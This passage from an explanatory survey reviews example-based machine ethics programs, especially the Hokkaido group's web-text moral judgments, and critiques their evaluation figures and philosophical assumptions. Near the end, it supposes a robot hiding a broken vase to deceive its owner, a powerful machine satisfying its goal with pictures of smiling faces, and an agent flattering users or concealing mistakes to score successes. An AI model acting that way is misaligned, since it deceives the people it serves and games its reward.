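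The programs needed little manual work for the range of acts they could accept. Rzepka and Araki counted 258 keywords in the 2015 system, divided into positive and negative. They objected that GenEth would need laborious and costly expert supervision to cover a wide range of situations, since each new kind of dilemma requires more judged cases. Their own keywords applied to every act, from eating bread to starting a war, but this meant that a poorly chosen keyword could affect every verdict.

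The researchers also changed the lexicons as they saw what worked. In 2015 they added "being killed" to the social consequences because it matched more text than "being executed" and improved the results. Unlike an execution, being killed is not necessarily a punishment, so it is weaker evidence of how society regards the act. Rzepka and Araki admitted that the new keywords were based less on Kohlberg's work.

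In their 2014 paper, Rzepka and Araki considered a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns from the web and from the people in its home. If a child tells it that dust is "people", it might conclude that cleaning is killing and refuse to work. They therefore wanted manufacturers to program in a few fixed statements about what the machine is and its basic functions, and thought new laws might be needed to ensure this.

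Researchers also have to redo some of the manual work for each language, because the if-forms belong to Japanese grammar and Nakamura's ten emotions come from Japanese literature. Rzepka and Araki thought that others could easily recreate their methods for any language with basic text-processing tools, suitable lexicons and enough text. Rzepka, Li and Araki began trying this with English and Chinese in *First Trials with Culture-Dependent Moral Commonsense Acquisition* (2018).

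## How far the web-text verdicts matched people's answers

The Hokkaido group tested its programs on phrases such as "stealing a car" or "eating a hamburger", and from 2012 compared their verdicts with those of human raters. The best published agreement was 77% in 2012 and 94% in 2016. However, the group kept changing the acts, the raters and the scoring, so the higher figure does not show that the program had improved.

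| Year | Acts tested | People who judged them | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | None | Lists of emotions and consequences |
| 2012 | 72 | 7 | 77% correct in the best setting |
| 2013 | 69 | 9 | F-score of 0.520 |
| 2015 | 68, 127 and 207 | 7, plus 2 for the added acts | F-score of 0.445 on the 68 acts |
| 2016 | 54 and 64 | 3 | 94% correct in the best setting, on which acts deserve praise |

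### The 2010 questionnaire

Komuda and colleagues first asked men aged 20 to 35 to judge twelve situations on a scale from −5 to 5. The situations included stealing a car, killing a sick dog, saving a man by accident and being robbed of $10 or $100. One question was whether the person acting deserved a punishment or a reward.

The respondents agreed completely on about 11% of the answers and reached 75% agreement on over 30%. These figures are hard to interpret because Komuda and colleagues did not report how many men took part, and complete agreement is far more likely in a small group. They also did not explain whether full agreement meant choosing the same number or only numbers on the same side of zero.

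Because full agreement was so rare, they left the twelve situations out of the program's first trial. They ran the program on 100 other phrases and gave their own comments on the results, without comparing its output with anyone's answers. Rzepka and Araki acknowledged two years later that this work had included no third-person evaluation.

Some of the output was as expected. For "son marrying someone", 96 of the 99 emotional words expressed joy or fondness. But one of the five words for "killing 3 people" also expressed joy. Komuda and colleagues suspected that the word came from something like a game review, where shooting three enemies is better than shooting two.

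The appendix contains stranger results that rest on more than a single word. Joy was the most frequent emotion for "telling a lie" (12 of 61 words) and "being deceived" (25 of 61), and it tied for first with excitement for "killing a criminal" (8 of 39 each). The program also listed penalties as the likely social consequence of having sex. Violent games cannot explain why the program associated joy with being deceived. A likelier cause is that it counted every emotional word in an extract, whether or not the word related to the act.

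### Where the 77.8% came from

In 2014, Rzepka and Araki wrote that their program agreed with humans in 77.8% of cases, citing a one-page paper from the Cognitive Science Society's 2012 conference. The figure probably comes from a test they described at more length in a technical report that July.

For this test, six men and one woman, all Japanese and aged 22 to 29, rated 72 acts from −5 (most unethical) to +5 (most ethical). They could give 0 to an act with no ethical significance, or mark an act as dependent on context. Rzepka and Araki counted an act as bad if its average rating was below −2.5, good if above +2.5, and ambiguous otherwise.

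Based on the raters' average scores, 30.5% of the acts were ambiguous, fewer than Rzepka and Araki had expected. But an act can be ambiguous by this measure without anyone having mixed feelings about it. If four raters give an act +4 and the other three give it 0, the average is about 2.3, so the act counts as ambiguous even though nobody thinks it wrong.

The version of the program that used Yahoo had a "recall" of 72%, and 55.1% of its verdicts were correct. The best blog version, which searched for verb stems and used the shortened list of emotional words, got 77% right. The blog version got 70.3% right with only the words for social consequences, and 40.7% with the full emotion lexicon.

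The recall of 72% must mean coverage, the share of acts for which the program gives any answer. In its usual sense, recall would be the share of all acts that the program judges correctly. Because each act has one right verdict, that share cannot exceed the share of the program's answers that are correct, which is 55.1%.

The 77% ("almost 78% of cases") is apparently also a share of only the acts the program could answer. Rzepka and Araki did not report the counts, but 21, 19 and 11 correct answers out of 27 would give 77.8%, 70.4% and 40.7%, which match the three published figures almost exactly. If this reconstruction is right, the program gave a verdict on 27 of the 72 acts and agreed with the raters on 21, or 29% of the whole list.

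With 27 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy is about 59% to 89%. The advantage of emotional words over social ones is a difference of two acts. Rzepka and Araki had also tried several versions of the program on the same acts, and the version that scores best in such a comparison will usually do somewhat worse on new material.

The figure 77.78% also appears in the 2013 workshop paper on Bentham's calculus, but there it is the share of correct results when Rzepka and Araki used the program to guess which instincts lie behind an act, not a measure of moral verdicts. Rzepka judged those results himself. For emotional consequences, Rzepka and Araki reported a precision of 78.2% and an F-score of 0.52 on 127 phrases. For social consequences, the figures were 70.5% and 0.48. They did not specify who decided whether these consequences were correct.

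### Good precision with few answers

Komuda and colleagues compared the blog and Yahoo versions again in 2013, using 69 acts. Seven men and two women aged 22 to 29 rated the acts on the same scale, with the same cut-offs. The F-score was 0.520 for the blog version and 0.502 for the Yahoo version. The blog version was considerably more precise, but it left many more acts unanswered.

The 27 answers reconstructed above show how this works. Suppose the program answers 27 of the 69 acts and gets 21 right. Its precision is 21/27, or 0.778. Its recall in the usual sense is 21/69, or 0.304, because it has found the right verdict for only 21 of the acts:

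F = 2 × 0.778 × 0.304 / (0.778 + 0.304) ≈ 0.44

This is lower than the published score. But if one puts coverage in place of recall, 27/69 or 0.391, the formula gives the published figure:

F = 2 × 0.778 × 0.391 / (0.778 + 0.391) ≈ 0.52

The match could be a coincidence, but it fits how Rzepka and Araki had used "recall" the year before. If the group calculated the score this way, the program got some credit for answering at all, even when the answer was wrong. Two fewer correct answers would also have almost erased the blog version's lead over Yahoo.

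Even with the usual definition, an F-score does not distinguish wrong answers from missing ones. A program that judged all 69 acts and got 30 right would have a precision, recall and F-score of about 0.43, close to the 0.44 above, but it would make 39 mistakes. The more cautious program would make 6 mistakes and give no verdict on 42 acts.

Komuda and colleagues preferred the cautious kind, because in conversation it is more natural to ignore an immoral remark than to misjudge an innocent one. This is reasonable for a chatbot, but not for a household robot that has to decide alone. If a program gives no verdict on 42 of 69 acts, the robot needs another way to decide about most of what it might do.

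### Fewer opposite verdicts in 2015

Rzepka and Araki next tried to reduce what they called explicit errors, in which the program called an act good and the raters called it bad, or the reverse. The 2015 version went back to conditional verb forms and ignored emotional words that came before the act or appeared in a negated phrase. On the 68 acts kept from the earlier survey, explicit errors fell from six to two, but the F-score also fell, from 0.467 to 0.445.

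The new version was right or half right on all six acts that the old version got wrong, but it got two others wrong. This is encouraging, but eight acts is a small sample. If each of the eight had been equally likely to go wrong in either version, a split at least as uneven as six to two would still occur about 29% of the time.

"Half right" refers to a change in the scoring that gave the program half a point if it called an act ambiguous and the raters called it bad. Rzepka and Araki made this change because people approach such questionnaires differently. Some raters thought of driving a car as a useful activity and others thought of accidents, and some marked eating a pig as ambiguous simply because some people object to it.

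Half credit makes sense for disagreements of this kind, but it also rewards a program for labelling acts ambiguous. The raters in the 2012 report found 30.5% of the acts ambiguous. A program that gave every act that label would get full credit for those and half credit for the rest, about 65% in total, without using any blog text. It would also never make an explicit error. Rzepka and Araki also calculated a strict score, with no credit for near misses, which better measures whether the program can tell good from bad.

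To test the program on more acts, they asked two male information science students, both 23, to write new phrases and judge each other's. This added 139 phrases to the original 68. The students had seen the existing list and often produced variations on it, such as "eating beef". One combined "driving a car" and "eating a cow" into "eating a car", which bloggers have little reason to mention. The program's low coverage on the larger set is partly due to unusual phrases like this.

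The added phrases exposed one weakness in the design. Searching the sentences on both sides of the one that mentioned the act helped keep precision fairly high on the sets of 68 and 127 acts. With all 207 acts the advantage was much less clear, and Rzepka and Araki decided to search only the sentence after the mention. The earlier advantage may have depended on the particular acts in the smaller sets.

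### Pets, wars and presidents

The two new explicit errors were "preventing conception" and "preventing a war". Most of the bloggers who mentioned consequences of preventing conception were writing about their pets' reactions. Their stories may have been accurate, but the raters were presumably thinking of people. Rzepka and Araki concluded that the program had to identify who does an act and to whom. Sorting participants into humans, animals and objects would not be enough, they argued, because a mother does not have the same ethical value for someone as a complete stranger.

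The program found few sentences about "preventing a war", and one of them was enough to change the result. A blogger had written that to prevent wars, it is not enough to tell children that war is a misery and a tragedy. The program counted "misery" and "tragedy" as two bad consequences of preventing a war. Both words came after the verb, so the new rule about word order did not exclude them.

Japanese grammar contributed to the mistake. The sentence used *tame*, which can introduce a purpose as well as a cause. The blogger was explaining what people must do to prevent wars, and the program treated this as a description of what happens when they do those things. Rzepka and Araki suggested testing each verb form separately and leaving out sentences that contain quotations.

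More blogs would probably have outweighed that one sentence, but they might not have solved the underlying problem. People who write about preventing something bad usually mention the bad thing. A program that counts emotional words without working out what they describe will therefore tend to give preventing war a worse score because of the words used to describe war.

"Killing a president" produced no verdict. The program found sentences about it, but none contained a word from the lexicons. Rzepka and Araki proposed searching for synonyms of "president", or running a second search on the descriptions in the sentences the program had found. A person would answer immediately, because a president is a human being and killing human beings is wrong. The program treated every phrase separately, so it could not apply its 2010 result for "someone has killed a man" to a president.

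### Who the raters were

The tests measured agreement with very few people, most of them young men. All the respondents in 2010 were men, as were six of the seven raters in 2012, seven of the nine in 2013 and both of the students who judged the added phrases in 2015. Such a sample is a poor standard for the moral views of average people, which the group wanted to capture. Only one woman rated the 72 acts in the 2012 test, which included having an abortion and forcing someone to have one.

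The raters agreed with each other on most of the acts. Rzepka and Araki found only two of the 68 on which raters took opposite sides, taking revenge and going to a love hotel (a hotel that rents rooms to couples by the hour). But the raters were similar to one another, and older raters or a more even mix of men and women might have disagreed about more of the acts. Only one student judged each of the 139 added phrases, so disagreement on those could not be measured.

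Rzepka and Araki also admitted that short descriptions are hard to judge because everyone imagines the details differently. They thought very short stories would work better, but the program could not yet process stories, so they would have had to rebuild it first.

### The 94% for praiseworthy acts

In 2016, the group turned to the narrower question of whether an act deserves praise. In *Praiseworthy Act Recognition Using Web-based Knowledge and Semantic Categories*, Rzepka, Matsumoto and Araki wanted companion robots to compliment a child or an elderly user at appropriate times. The judges were a woman in her fifties, a male university student and a girl at secondary school. They were more varied than the earlier judges, but there were only three of them.

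The researchers used two sets of acts. For the first, they generated 119 phrases automatically from common verbs and nouns, and the three judges labelled each one praiseworthy, not praiseworthy or hard to tell, which left 54 acts with a clear majority. For the second, the same judges made up 64 acts, half of them praiseworthy, such as passing an exam, and half not, such as breaking a promise.

The 94% covers only 50 of the 64 acts that the judges wrote, because the program found no answer for the other 14. It got 47 right, which is 73% of the whole set. On the 54 automatically generated acts, the best result was 85.2%, with an answer for every act.

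The judges' own acts were probably easier, because people asked to invent praiseworthy and unpraiseworthy acts will think of clear examples. Selecting the 54 had already removed the doubtful cases from the other set. The program had only two verdicts to choose from, so guessing would have been right about half the time.

With the emotional and social lexicons combined, the program judged 44 of the 64 acts and got 90.9% of those right. It reached 94% only after Rzepka and colleagues added a Japanese word list that sorts 32,600 words by meaning. They collected blog sentences about acts that people had labelled, counted which categories of words were more common around praiseworthy acts and which around the others, and added points to the program's scoring accordingly. They tried several combinations of these points and kept the most accurate one.

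Some of the resulting categories, such as talents and planning, are obviously connected with praise. But one of the categories that counted against an act was birds. A bird in a blog entry has no clear bearing on whether an act deserves praise, so the connection probably reflects the particular acts in the sample. Rzepka and colleagues did not describe a separate set of acts reserved for a final test, so some of the improvement may come from tuning the program to the acts it was tested on.

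Without any lexicon, these categories gave 46 correct answers out of 50. Adding the emotional and social words raised this to 47. The record score is therefore weak evidence for the group's original idea that a program can judge an act by the feelings and social reactions that follow it. The 90.9% score from the lexicons alone is better evidence, though it covers only 44 acts.

### Comparisons between the papers

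The 94% agreement in 2016 is not directly comparable with the 77.8% from four years earlier. The earlier program classified acts as good, bad or ambiguous, while the later one only classified them as deserving praise or not. None of the acts in the 2016 test came from the earlier list, and the judges were different people.

The F-scores of 0.520 in 2013 and 0.445 in 2015 do not show a decline either. In the 2015 paper, Rzepka and Araki gave their earlier blog system a score of 0.467. If this was the version that had scored 0.520, its score fell although the program had not changed, perhaps because of half credit or a slightly different set of acts. Only the comparison between 0.467 and 0.445 is reasonably safe, because the same paper reports both scores for the same 68 acts.

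Even the basic survey details differ between papers. The 2012 report has seven raters and 72 acts, the 2013 article has nine raters and 69 acts, and the 2015 paper has seven raters and 68 acts but refers to the 2012 report. The group did not explain these differences. They are small, but two or three acts can decide which version scores higher.

Comparisons within one paper are more reliable if both versions judge the same acts. A program that judges only the easy ones will look more precise than a program that attempts them all. Komuda and colleagues checked for this in 2013 by looking at Yahoo's results on only the acts that the blog version had judged. The gap in precision shrank, but the blog version was still 25 percentage points ahead.

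## What the systems assumed about learning morality from examples

Agreement with raters or an ethics board is worth having only if those people were right and their answers carry over to new cases. The tests could not show whether the people were right, so the builders had to rely on assumptions. Five of them matter most:

| Assumption | Systems that relied on it |
|---|---|
| The judgments in the examples are right | MedEthEx and GenEth (ethicists), Guarini's network (its trainer), the Hokkaido programs (people who write on the web) |
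| People can list the morally relevant features in advance | All of them, though GenEth lets an ethicist add features |
| Similar cases deserve similar verdicts | MedEthEx, GenEth and Guarini's network; McLaren's programs assumed only that similar cases are worth comparing |
| A record of what people judge can stand in for what is right | Mainly the Hokkaido programs |
| A machine that knows the right judgment will act on it | The Hokkaido group's plans for robots |

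### Whether the judgments are right

The Andersons trusted the moral judgment of ethicists, while the Hokkaido group trusted that of the public. In 2005, Rzepka and Araki conceded that the majority may sometimes be wrong, but thought that such errors were harmless. They pointed out that few people know the latest satellite measurement of Mount Everest's height, and that this makes no difference to their daily lives. The comparison does not work well for morality, because a minority suffers every day if most people believe it deserves contempt.

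By 2014, Rzepka and Araki held a more careful version, that most people are usually right when they judge others, even if they are wrong about why. This fits the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that moral verdicts come from fast, unconscious reactions and that people find their reasons afterwards. If Haidt is right, a blogger's anger at a thief may be better evidence than the blogger's opinions about property.

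The best argument for trusting a crowd is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, it applies to a vote between two options, one of which is correct. Every voter must have the same probability of being right, and it must be above one half. The votes must also be independent, so that one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its probability of being right approaches 1.

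With three judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

If each of 101 judges is right 60% of the time, the probability that a majority is right is about 98%, found by adding the probabilities of every result from 51 correct votes to 101. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, that probability falls to about 2%, and adding more judges lowers it further. The size of the web therefore helps only on questions that people get right more often than wrong.

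Independence is the harder condition to meet. People who have never spoken can still make the same mistake because the same thing misled them. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argued that this is normal in court and in many expert panels. If a lying witness is convincing, extra jurors will be convinced too. The group's accuracy is limited by how often the shared evidence points the right way.

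A crowd with shared errors can even do worse than its average member. Suppose that bloggers all grew up with the same customs, which are sound on half of all moral questions and unjust on the other half. Each blogger is right 90% of the time on the first half and 30% of the time on the second, or 60% overall. In a large group of these bloggers, the majority view will be right on almost all of the first half and wrong on almost all of the second, so it will be right only about 50% of the time.

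The Hokkaido group's early rule that two-thirds must agree changes these figures. Suppose each counted word is an independent vote. If 101 votes are each right 60% of the time, the chance that at least 68 of them agree on the right answer is only about 8%, and the program will nearly always call the act ambiguous. The rule therefore gives up most of the benefit of Condorcet's theorem in return for some protection against error. If each vote is right 40% of the time, the program reaches a confident wrong verdict in about 8% of cases, whereas a simple majority would be wrong in 98%. The rule does not protect against a prejudice that 80% of writers share.

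Rzepka and Araki noted that groups lose their advantage when a charismatic person influences the members. They also could not be sure that the average opinion of Japanese bloggers represented the whole society, even though they are usually anonymous and seem to write openly. Researchers at Duke University were more hopeful about crowds, and The Outline quoted their claim that a system combining many people's moral views may be morally better than any individual. This is plausible for mistakes peculiar to individuals, which tend to cancel out. But the article also reported the criticism that such samples are biased, and combining views does not remove the errors a biased sample produces.

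Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, wrote that not everybody has expertise in ethics, which takes much study and experience. If experts are more reliable, a few of them can replace a crowd. Five independent experts who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority about 94% of the time. However, ethicists read many of the same books, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent.

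Moral experts are also hard to identify. People can check an ethicist's verdict only against other moral judgments, not against an observable outcome as they can with a weather forecast. The philosopher David Estlund raised a similar problem for government by experts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he grants that some citizens judge better than others but denies that anyone can identify them beyond reasonable doubt.

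The Andersons used cases on which ethicists agree. This keeps open disputes out of the training set, but not errors shared by a whole profession. Around 1960, most American doctors preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. By the end of the 1970s, nearly all preferred to tell them. A program trained on the earlier consensus would have advised doctors to withhold the diagnosis.

Experts usually give reasons, an advantage that Condorcet's theorem leaves out. When the engineers' Board of Ethical Review publishes an opinion, a reader can dispute any step that seems wrong. A count of angry words in blogs gives the reader much less to examine.

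### Whether people can list the relevant features

A program can use only the features included in its description of a case, and people decided in advance which features could be included. *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* objects that a situation may have infinitely many morally relevant features. The next case may depend on a feature that appeared in none of the examples, however well the system learned from them.

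Suppose a patient with infectious tuberculosis understands the risks and freely refuses treatment. MedEthEx has no separate entry for the danger to the patient's family. A health worker could try to count that danger as harm, but the advice would not change, because the program's rule lets a fully autonomous refusal outweigh any amount of harm. The rule is defensible when only the patient bears the consequences. The program had no example from which to learn that limit, because all four training cases depended on what would happen to the patient.

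The Andersons did not claim to have a complete list of relevant features and duties. Their Machine Ethics website describes a process that determines them from cases on which there is consensus. If an ethicist using GenEth gives opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores, the ethicist learns that something is missing. This works well during training, but once the program is in use, new cases arrive without verdicts. Nothing then contradicts the old rule, so the program applies it without any sign of trouble.

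In 2015, Rzepka and Araki worried about the burden of supervising GenEth and that the indefinite number of possible conditions could cause problems for its learning. Their own method lets the public supply the details, since people who write about a theft mention whatever seemed important to them. But the program then discards everything except the words in its lexicons.

In 2010, Komuda and colleagues had planned a longer list of features, in eight categories: consequences for the person acting, motivation, intention, reputation, other people's reactions, relationships, law and etiquette. A program that covered all eight could still miss a wrong that leaves no trace in what people report. Someone who secretly reads a friend's diary may feel no shame and write only that it was funny. If the friend never finds out, there is no anger or punishment to count.

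In 2013, Komuda and colleagues avoided part of the problem by arguing that machine ethics is about evaluating the information a machine receives, and that collecting more information is a separate matter. This is a reasonable way to divide up research, but it means that whoever describes the case makes part of the moral decision. For example, "He stole a car" and "he drove a woman in labour to hospital in a stranger's car" can describe the same event, and a program may judge them differently.

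### Whether similar cases deserve similar verdicts

Past cases are a good guide to new ones only if similar cases usually have similar right answers. Particularists such as Jonathan Dancy can accept that two cases alike in every respect require the same verdict, but real cases are never exactly alike, so a program has to rely on a few shared features. Those features may lead it to the wrong verdict if Dancy is right that a feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another.

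The same feature of an act can count morally against it in one situation and for it in another. For example, the fact that a statement is misleading counts against making it when a lawyer is advising a client, but can count in favour of making it in a poker game, because the point of a bluff is to mislead the other players.

This differs from a case in which one consideration outweighs another. Komuda and colleagues pointed out that people judge stealing a car less harshly if the thief uses it to take a pregnant woman to hospital. A generalist can easily explain this by saying that taking someone's property still counts against the act, but the emergency matters more. In the poker game, by contrast, the misleading effect of a bluff does not seem to count against it at all.

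Generalists can reply that the poker example describes the feature too loosely, and that the feature that counts against a statement is misleading someone who has not agreed to a game of deception. Particularists will then look for an exception to the new principle. A woman whose friends are planning a surprise party has not agreed to any game, yet her friends may have good reason to tell her a story precisely because it will mislead her. Generalists can add another qualification, and the exchange can continue for a long time.

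Examples alone are unlikely to settle the dispute, because particularists cannot examine every possible principle and generalists have not produced a complete set. The number of qualifications a particular job requires matters more to a programmer. A program for one medical dilemma may need only a few, whereas a household robot may need many more because it could encounter situations as varied as jokes, card games and surprise parties.

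The systems also differ in whether they could learn a reversal. Every clause in the Andersons' rules sets minimum scores, so an action that is preferable under a clause remains preferable when its score on any duty rises. No set of training cases could therefore teach the program that a higher score on some duty makes an action worse. If an ethicist entered the lawyer's case and the poker case into GenEth, with misleading the listener as the only feature recorded for each, the program would report a contradiction, and the ethicist would have to split the feature in two. This generalism follows from the form of the Andersons' rules, although they did not program it as a moral principle.

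Guarini's network has no such restriction, so in principle it could learn a reversal if its training examples contained one.

The Hokkaido group was sympathetic to this side of particularism. Rzepka and Araki wrote in 2005 that universal rules often fail because of context, and that their program should search for as many exceptions as possible. They noted that escaping is neutral in itself but becomes negative as part of a robbery. The later programs gave each search phrase a single overall verdict, so they could account for context only if the user included it in the phrase.

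Comparing cases can be useful even if Dancy is right. Suppose the engineers' board excuses one engineer for keeping quiet about a danger, then criticises another who did much the same. The second engineer can reasonably ask what the difference was, and the board owes him an answer whether or not it can state a general principle. Truth-Teller suits this use because it lists differences as well as similarities and does not infer a verdict from either.

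### Whether recorded opinion can stand in for what is right

Descriptive ethics studies what people consider right, and normative ethics asks how they ought to judge. Komuda and colleagues argued in 2013 that the normative approach was of little use to machine ethics, mainly because philosophical theory contributes almost nothing to the field until an engineer can see how to implement it. A robot could not follow Asimov's law against harming humans, for example, without some way to predict harm.

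Komuda and colleagues also proposed an "AI Ockham's razor", by which designers should add intelligence to a machine only where it is essential. A self-driving car needs a rule to avoid collisions, but adding the information that collisions may harm people will not make it drive any better. They thought people could often agree on rules without agreeing on reasons. They expected to find a prohibition on killing in every major religion and philosophical system, each with its own justification.

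The car example works only if the car can avoid every collision. If it must hit either a cardboard box or a cyclist, the rule alone gives no basis for choosing, but the reason for the rule does. Similarly, agreement about killing tends to break down over war, self-defence and euthanasia, where different justifications can lead to different answers.

Jun Kyung You's *Moral Artifacts* (2019) criticised a similar attitude in AI ethics research generally. It argued that researchers expect moral philosophy to supply a ready-to-use formal specification, and raise ethical questions only as far as the spread of AI requires. Komuda and colleagues are open to this criticism when they judge a theory's contribution by whether engineers can use it. But they were right that a principle can't improve a machine's behaviour if no machine can apply it.

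Their positive argument was that if a conscience is roughly an estimate of what others think, a program might build one from the web. They quoted Jeremy Taylor, a seventeenth-century Christian thinker, who called conscience in most men "an anticipation of the opinions of others". They also cited psychological research on how children acquire a conscience by learning emotional patterns from other people.

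This may explain where a conscience comes from, but it does not show that the conscience is right. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn grew up among slaveholders, and his conscience torments him for helping Jim escape slavery. A program that perfectly predicted his neighbours' opinions would have classified the escape as theft. *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* makes the same objection to machines that learn from ordinary people's judgments, because such machines may inherit people's prejudices and even strengthen them.

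Komuda and colleagues had given a household example of the problem in 2010. If parents ground their child for a day for killing a hamster but for a week for eating sweets before dinner, the child will conclude that eating the sweets was worse. A program that learns from reports of punishment can make the same mistake.

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) pointed out that "values" can mean either what people prefer or ethical principles that someone can reasonably defend, and that we learn about the two in different ways. A survey can establish that most residents of a street don't want a homeless shelter there, but we need an argument to establish whether keeping the shelter out is fair.

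The best reply is that people have access to moral truth only through somebody's judgments. Philosophers also test their theories against what people think about particular cases. Recorded opinion can therefore be legitimate evidence of what is right, as long as the builders do not treat it as the definition of what is right. Condorcet's theorem relies on the same distinction, because it assumes that the correct answer does not depend on the vote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, standards that a society constructed before the vote would be enough to meet this assumption, even if there are no moral facts independent of all human beings.

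In 2013, Komuda and colleagues adopted Aristotle's definition of the good as what everybody desires. If the average opinion determines what is right, the majority can never be mistaken, so Condorcet's theorem gives no additional reason to trust it. A builder who treats the average opinion only as evidence of what is right needs a way to notice when it is misleading.

In 2014 Rzepka and Araki suggested checking the crowd's opinions against trusted sources, such as highly cited research papers, and combining knowledge from several languages. A year later they described a future "doubt mechanism" that would compare the results from Japanese blogs with those from blogs in other languages, scientific papers and legal documents. By 2018 Rzepka and colleagues had run preliminary tests in English and Chinese.

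These sources would catch different errors. Scientific papers could correct false beliefs that lead to bad moral judgments, such as the belief that a harmless illness is contagious. Blogs in other languages could reveal that a verdict reflects a local custom. But Rzepka and Araki recognised that cultures may also disagree deeply, giving the example of Osama bin Laden, whom some groups considered a hero. Comparing languages would show the program that people disagree about him, but would not be enough to decide who is right.

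Legal documents usually state rules more carefully than bloggers do, and courts publish reasons for their decisions. But laws can be as unjust as opinions, and the law was also against Huckleberry Finn. All three remedies check human records against other human records, which is still worth doing if their errors are less correlated than those of bloggers in one country. For housework robots, phones and cars, Rzepka and Araki thought the crowd's experience was enough without this check.

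### Whether a machine that knows what is right will do it

Komuda and colleagues began their 2013 article by claiming that the sentence "Socrates was right!" sums up most theoretical work in machine ethics. Socrates held that to know what is right is to be righteous. They admitted that this is too optimistic about human beings, who often act from egoism. They argued that machines lack egoism, so the real problem is teaching them good from wrong. They also thought that a machine would obey its programmed commands absolutely.

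They took Socrates' view from Aristotle's *Eudemian Ethics*, where Aristotle reports it in order to criticise it. He replies that people want to be brave, not just to know what bravery is, as they want to be healthy and not just to know what health is.

For a simple robot, Komuda and colleagues' conclusion is reasonable. A programmer can instruct the robot to perform only acts that the moral program classifies as good, and the robot has no wishes of its own that might interfere. But without that instruction, the moral program would produce the same verdicts and they would not affect the robot's behaviour. McLaren's advisory programs never needed such an instruction, because a person decides what to do with their output.

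A machine represents human values if it can accurately predict what people approve of and condemn. It is motivated by those values if they determine what it tries to achieve. A machine can represent values without being motivated by them. Suppose a robot's only goal is to finish the housework quickly, and it breaks a vase. It could use the Hokkaido program to predict that its owner will be angry, then hide the pieces to avoid a delay. Although the robot has no egoism, its accurate moral knowledge helps it deceive its owner.

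Early writers on the risks of advanced AI treated motivation as a separate problem. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) agreed that machines need not share the competitive motives that evolution gave humans. But he concluded that people have to design the motives of intelligent machines, and he called for a broad political movement to regulate them. In a 2012 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the general point more strongly, arguing that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. If so, a machine could understand ethics very well and still pursue something else.

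In 2009, Rzepka and colleagues in the Hokkaido group described their aim as developing what the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had named "Friendly AI", and cited his paper on AI and global risk. In that paper, Yudkowsky criticised Hibbard's earlier proposal to have machines learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then to make what the machines learned their basic motive. Yudkowsky objected that a sufficiently powerful machine might satisfy this motive by filling the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Such a machine could know that nobody wanted this, but the knowledge would not change its goal.

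The objection also bears on the three stages of development that Komuda and colleagues planned in 2013. They would first build a moral adviser, which would suggest that the user reconsider an act without claiming the right to judge it. The next stage was an artificial conscience that would also look back on what the machine had done. The resulting agent would examine people's emotional reactions to its acts and mark each act as a success or a failure. If the agent tried to maximize its successes, it could do so by helping people, but also by flattering them or hiding its mistakes.

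By 2015, Rzepka and Araki had given their planned agent a single rule, to increase the user's well-being without ever violating common sense. The blogs could help the agent predict which acts people would regard as violations of common sense, but its reason to avoid those acts came from the rule its programmers had supplied.

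## Why the approaches stayed marginal

In 2015, Rzepka and Araki wrote that a Roomba vacuum cleaner, a phone or a pair of glasses could easily run their moral judgment program, but they did not report any product that did. Two surveys of machine ethics contain no evidence that the other example-based systems went much further. Most of the systems in those surveys start from a theory.

### A minority in a small field

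*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) searched eight databases with no date limit and found 49 papers that described an ethical machine in enough detail to build it. The oldest is a 1994 paper on Truth-Teller and the newest are from 2018, or about two papers a year. The real output was somewhat higher, because the survey kept only one paper when an author had described similar systems in several.

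The survey's appendix summarises 31 top-down systems, 12 hybrids and 7 bottom-up ones, counting two programs from one paper separately. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists 32 top-down entries, 8 hybrids and 12 bottom-up ones in a selection that runs to 2024 and is not meant to be exhaustive.

The two surveys classify some of the older systems differently:

| System | Tolmeijer and colleagues | Zhong and colleagues |
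|---|---|---|
| Truth-Teller and SIROCCO | Top-down | Bottom-up |
| MedEthEx | Hybrid | Hybrid |
| GenEth | Hybrid | Not classified |
| Guarini's network | Hybrid | Bottom-up |
| Hokkaido programs | Not classified | Not classified |

Tolmeijer and colleagues classed case-based reasoning as top-down because it applies knowledge people have already gathered, but Zhong and colleagues classed it as bottom-up because it relies on examples. The labels are loose in other ways too. One of the seven bottom-up entries in the 2020 survey is a theorem prover that checks sets of norms for consistency, which is not an obvious case of learning from examples.

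The broadest count, which adds McLaren's two programs to all the hybrid and bottom-up entries, is 21 of the 50 systems in the 2020 survey. But it includes Arkin's military robots, which mainly follow the laws of war. Only about 10% of the papers relied on learning alone.

The Hokkaido group is almost absent from the two surveys. Tolmeijer and colleagues (2020) cited its 2017 paper once, as an example of using ordinary people's morality, and Zhong and colleagues (2025) left the group out of their tables. This may have more to do with the surveys' scope than with the quality of the group's work. The 2020 survey covered machines with an explicit ethical theory, and the 2025 survey excluded research that analyses human moral judgments through social media text.

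Other researchers used the ideas behind the systems more often than the systems themselves. Meisam Azad-Manjiri (2014) trained a decision tree on the judgments of biomedical ethicists, using the same textbook principles as MedEthEx. Don Howard and Ioan Muntean (2017) followed Guarini in using neural networks. According to Zhong and colleagues, Guarini's networks were still among the few concrete examples of a moral agent that learns at that time. The Andersons had published GenEth's code, but the surveys describe only two later applications of their method, and the Andersons co-authored both. One was for an eldercare robot, and the other drew rules from public opinion.

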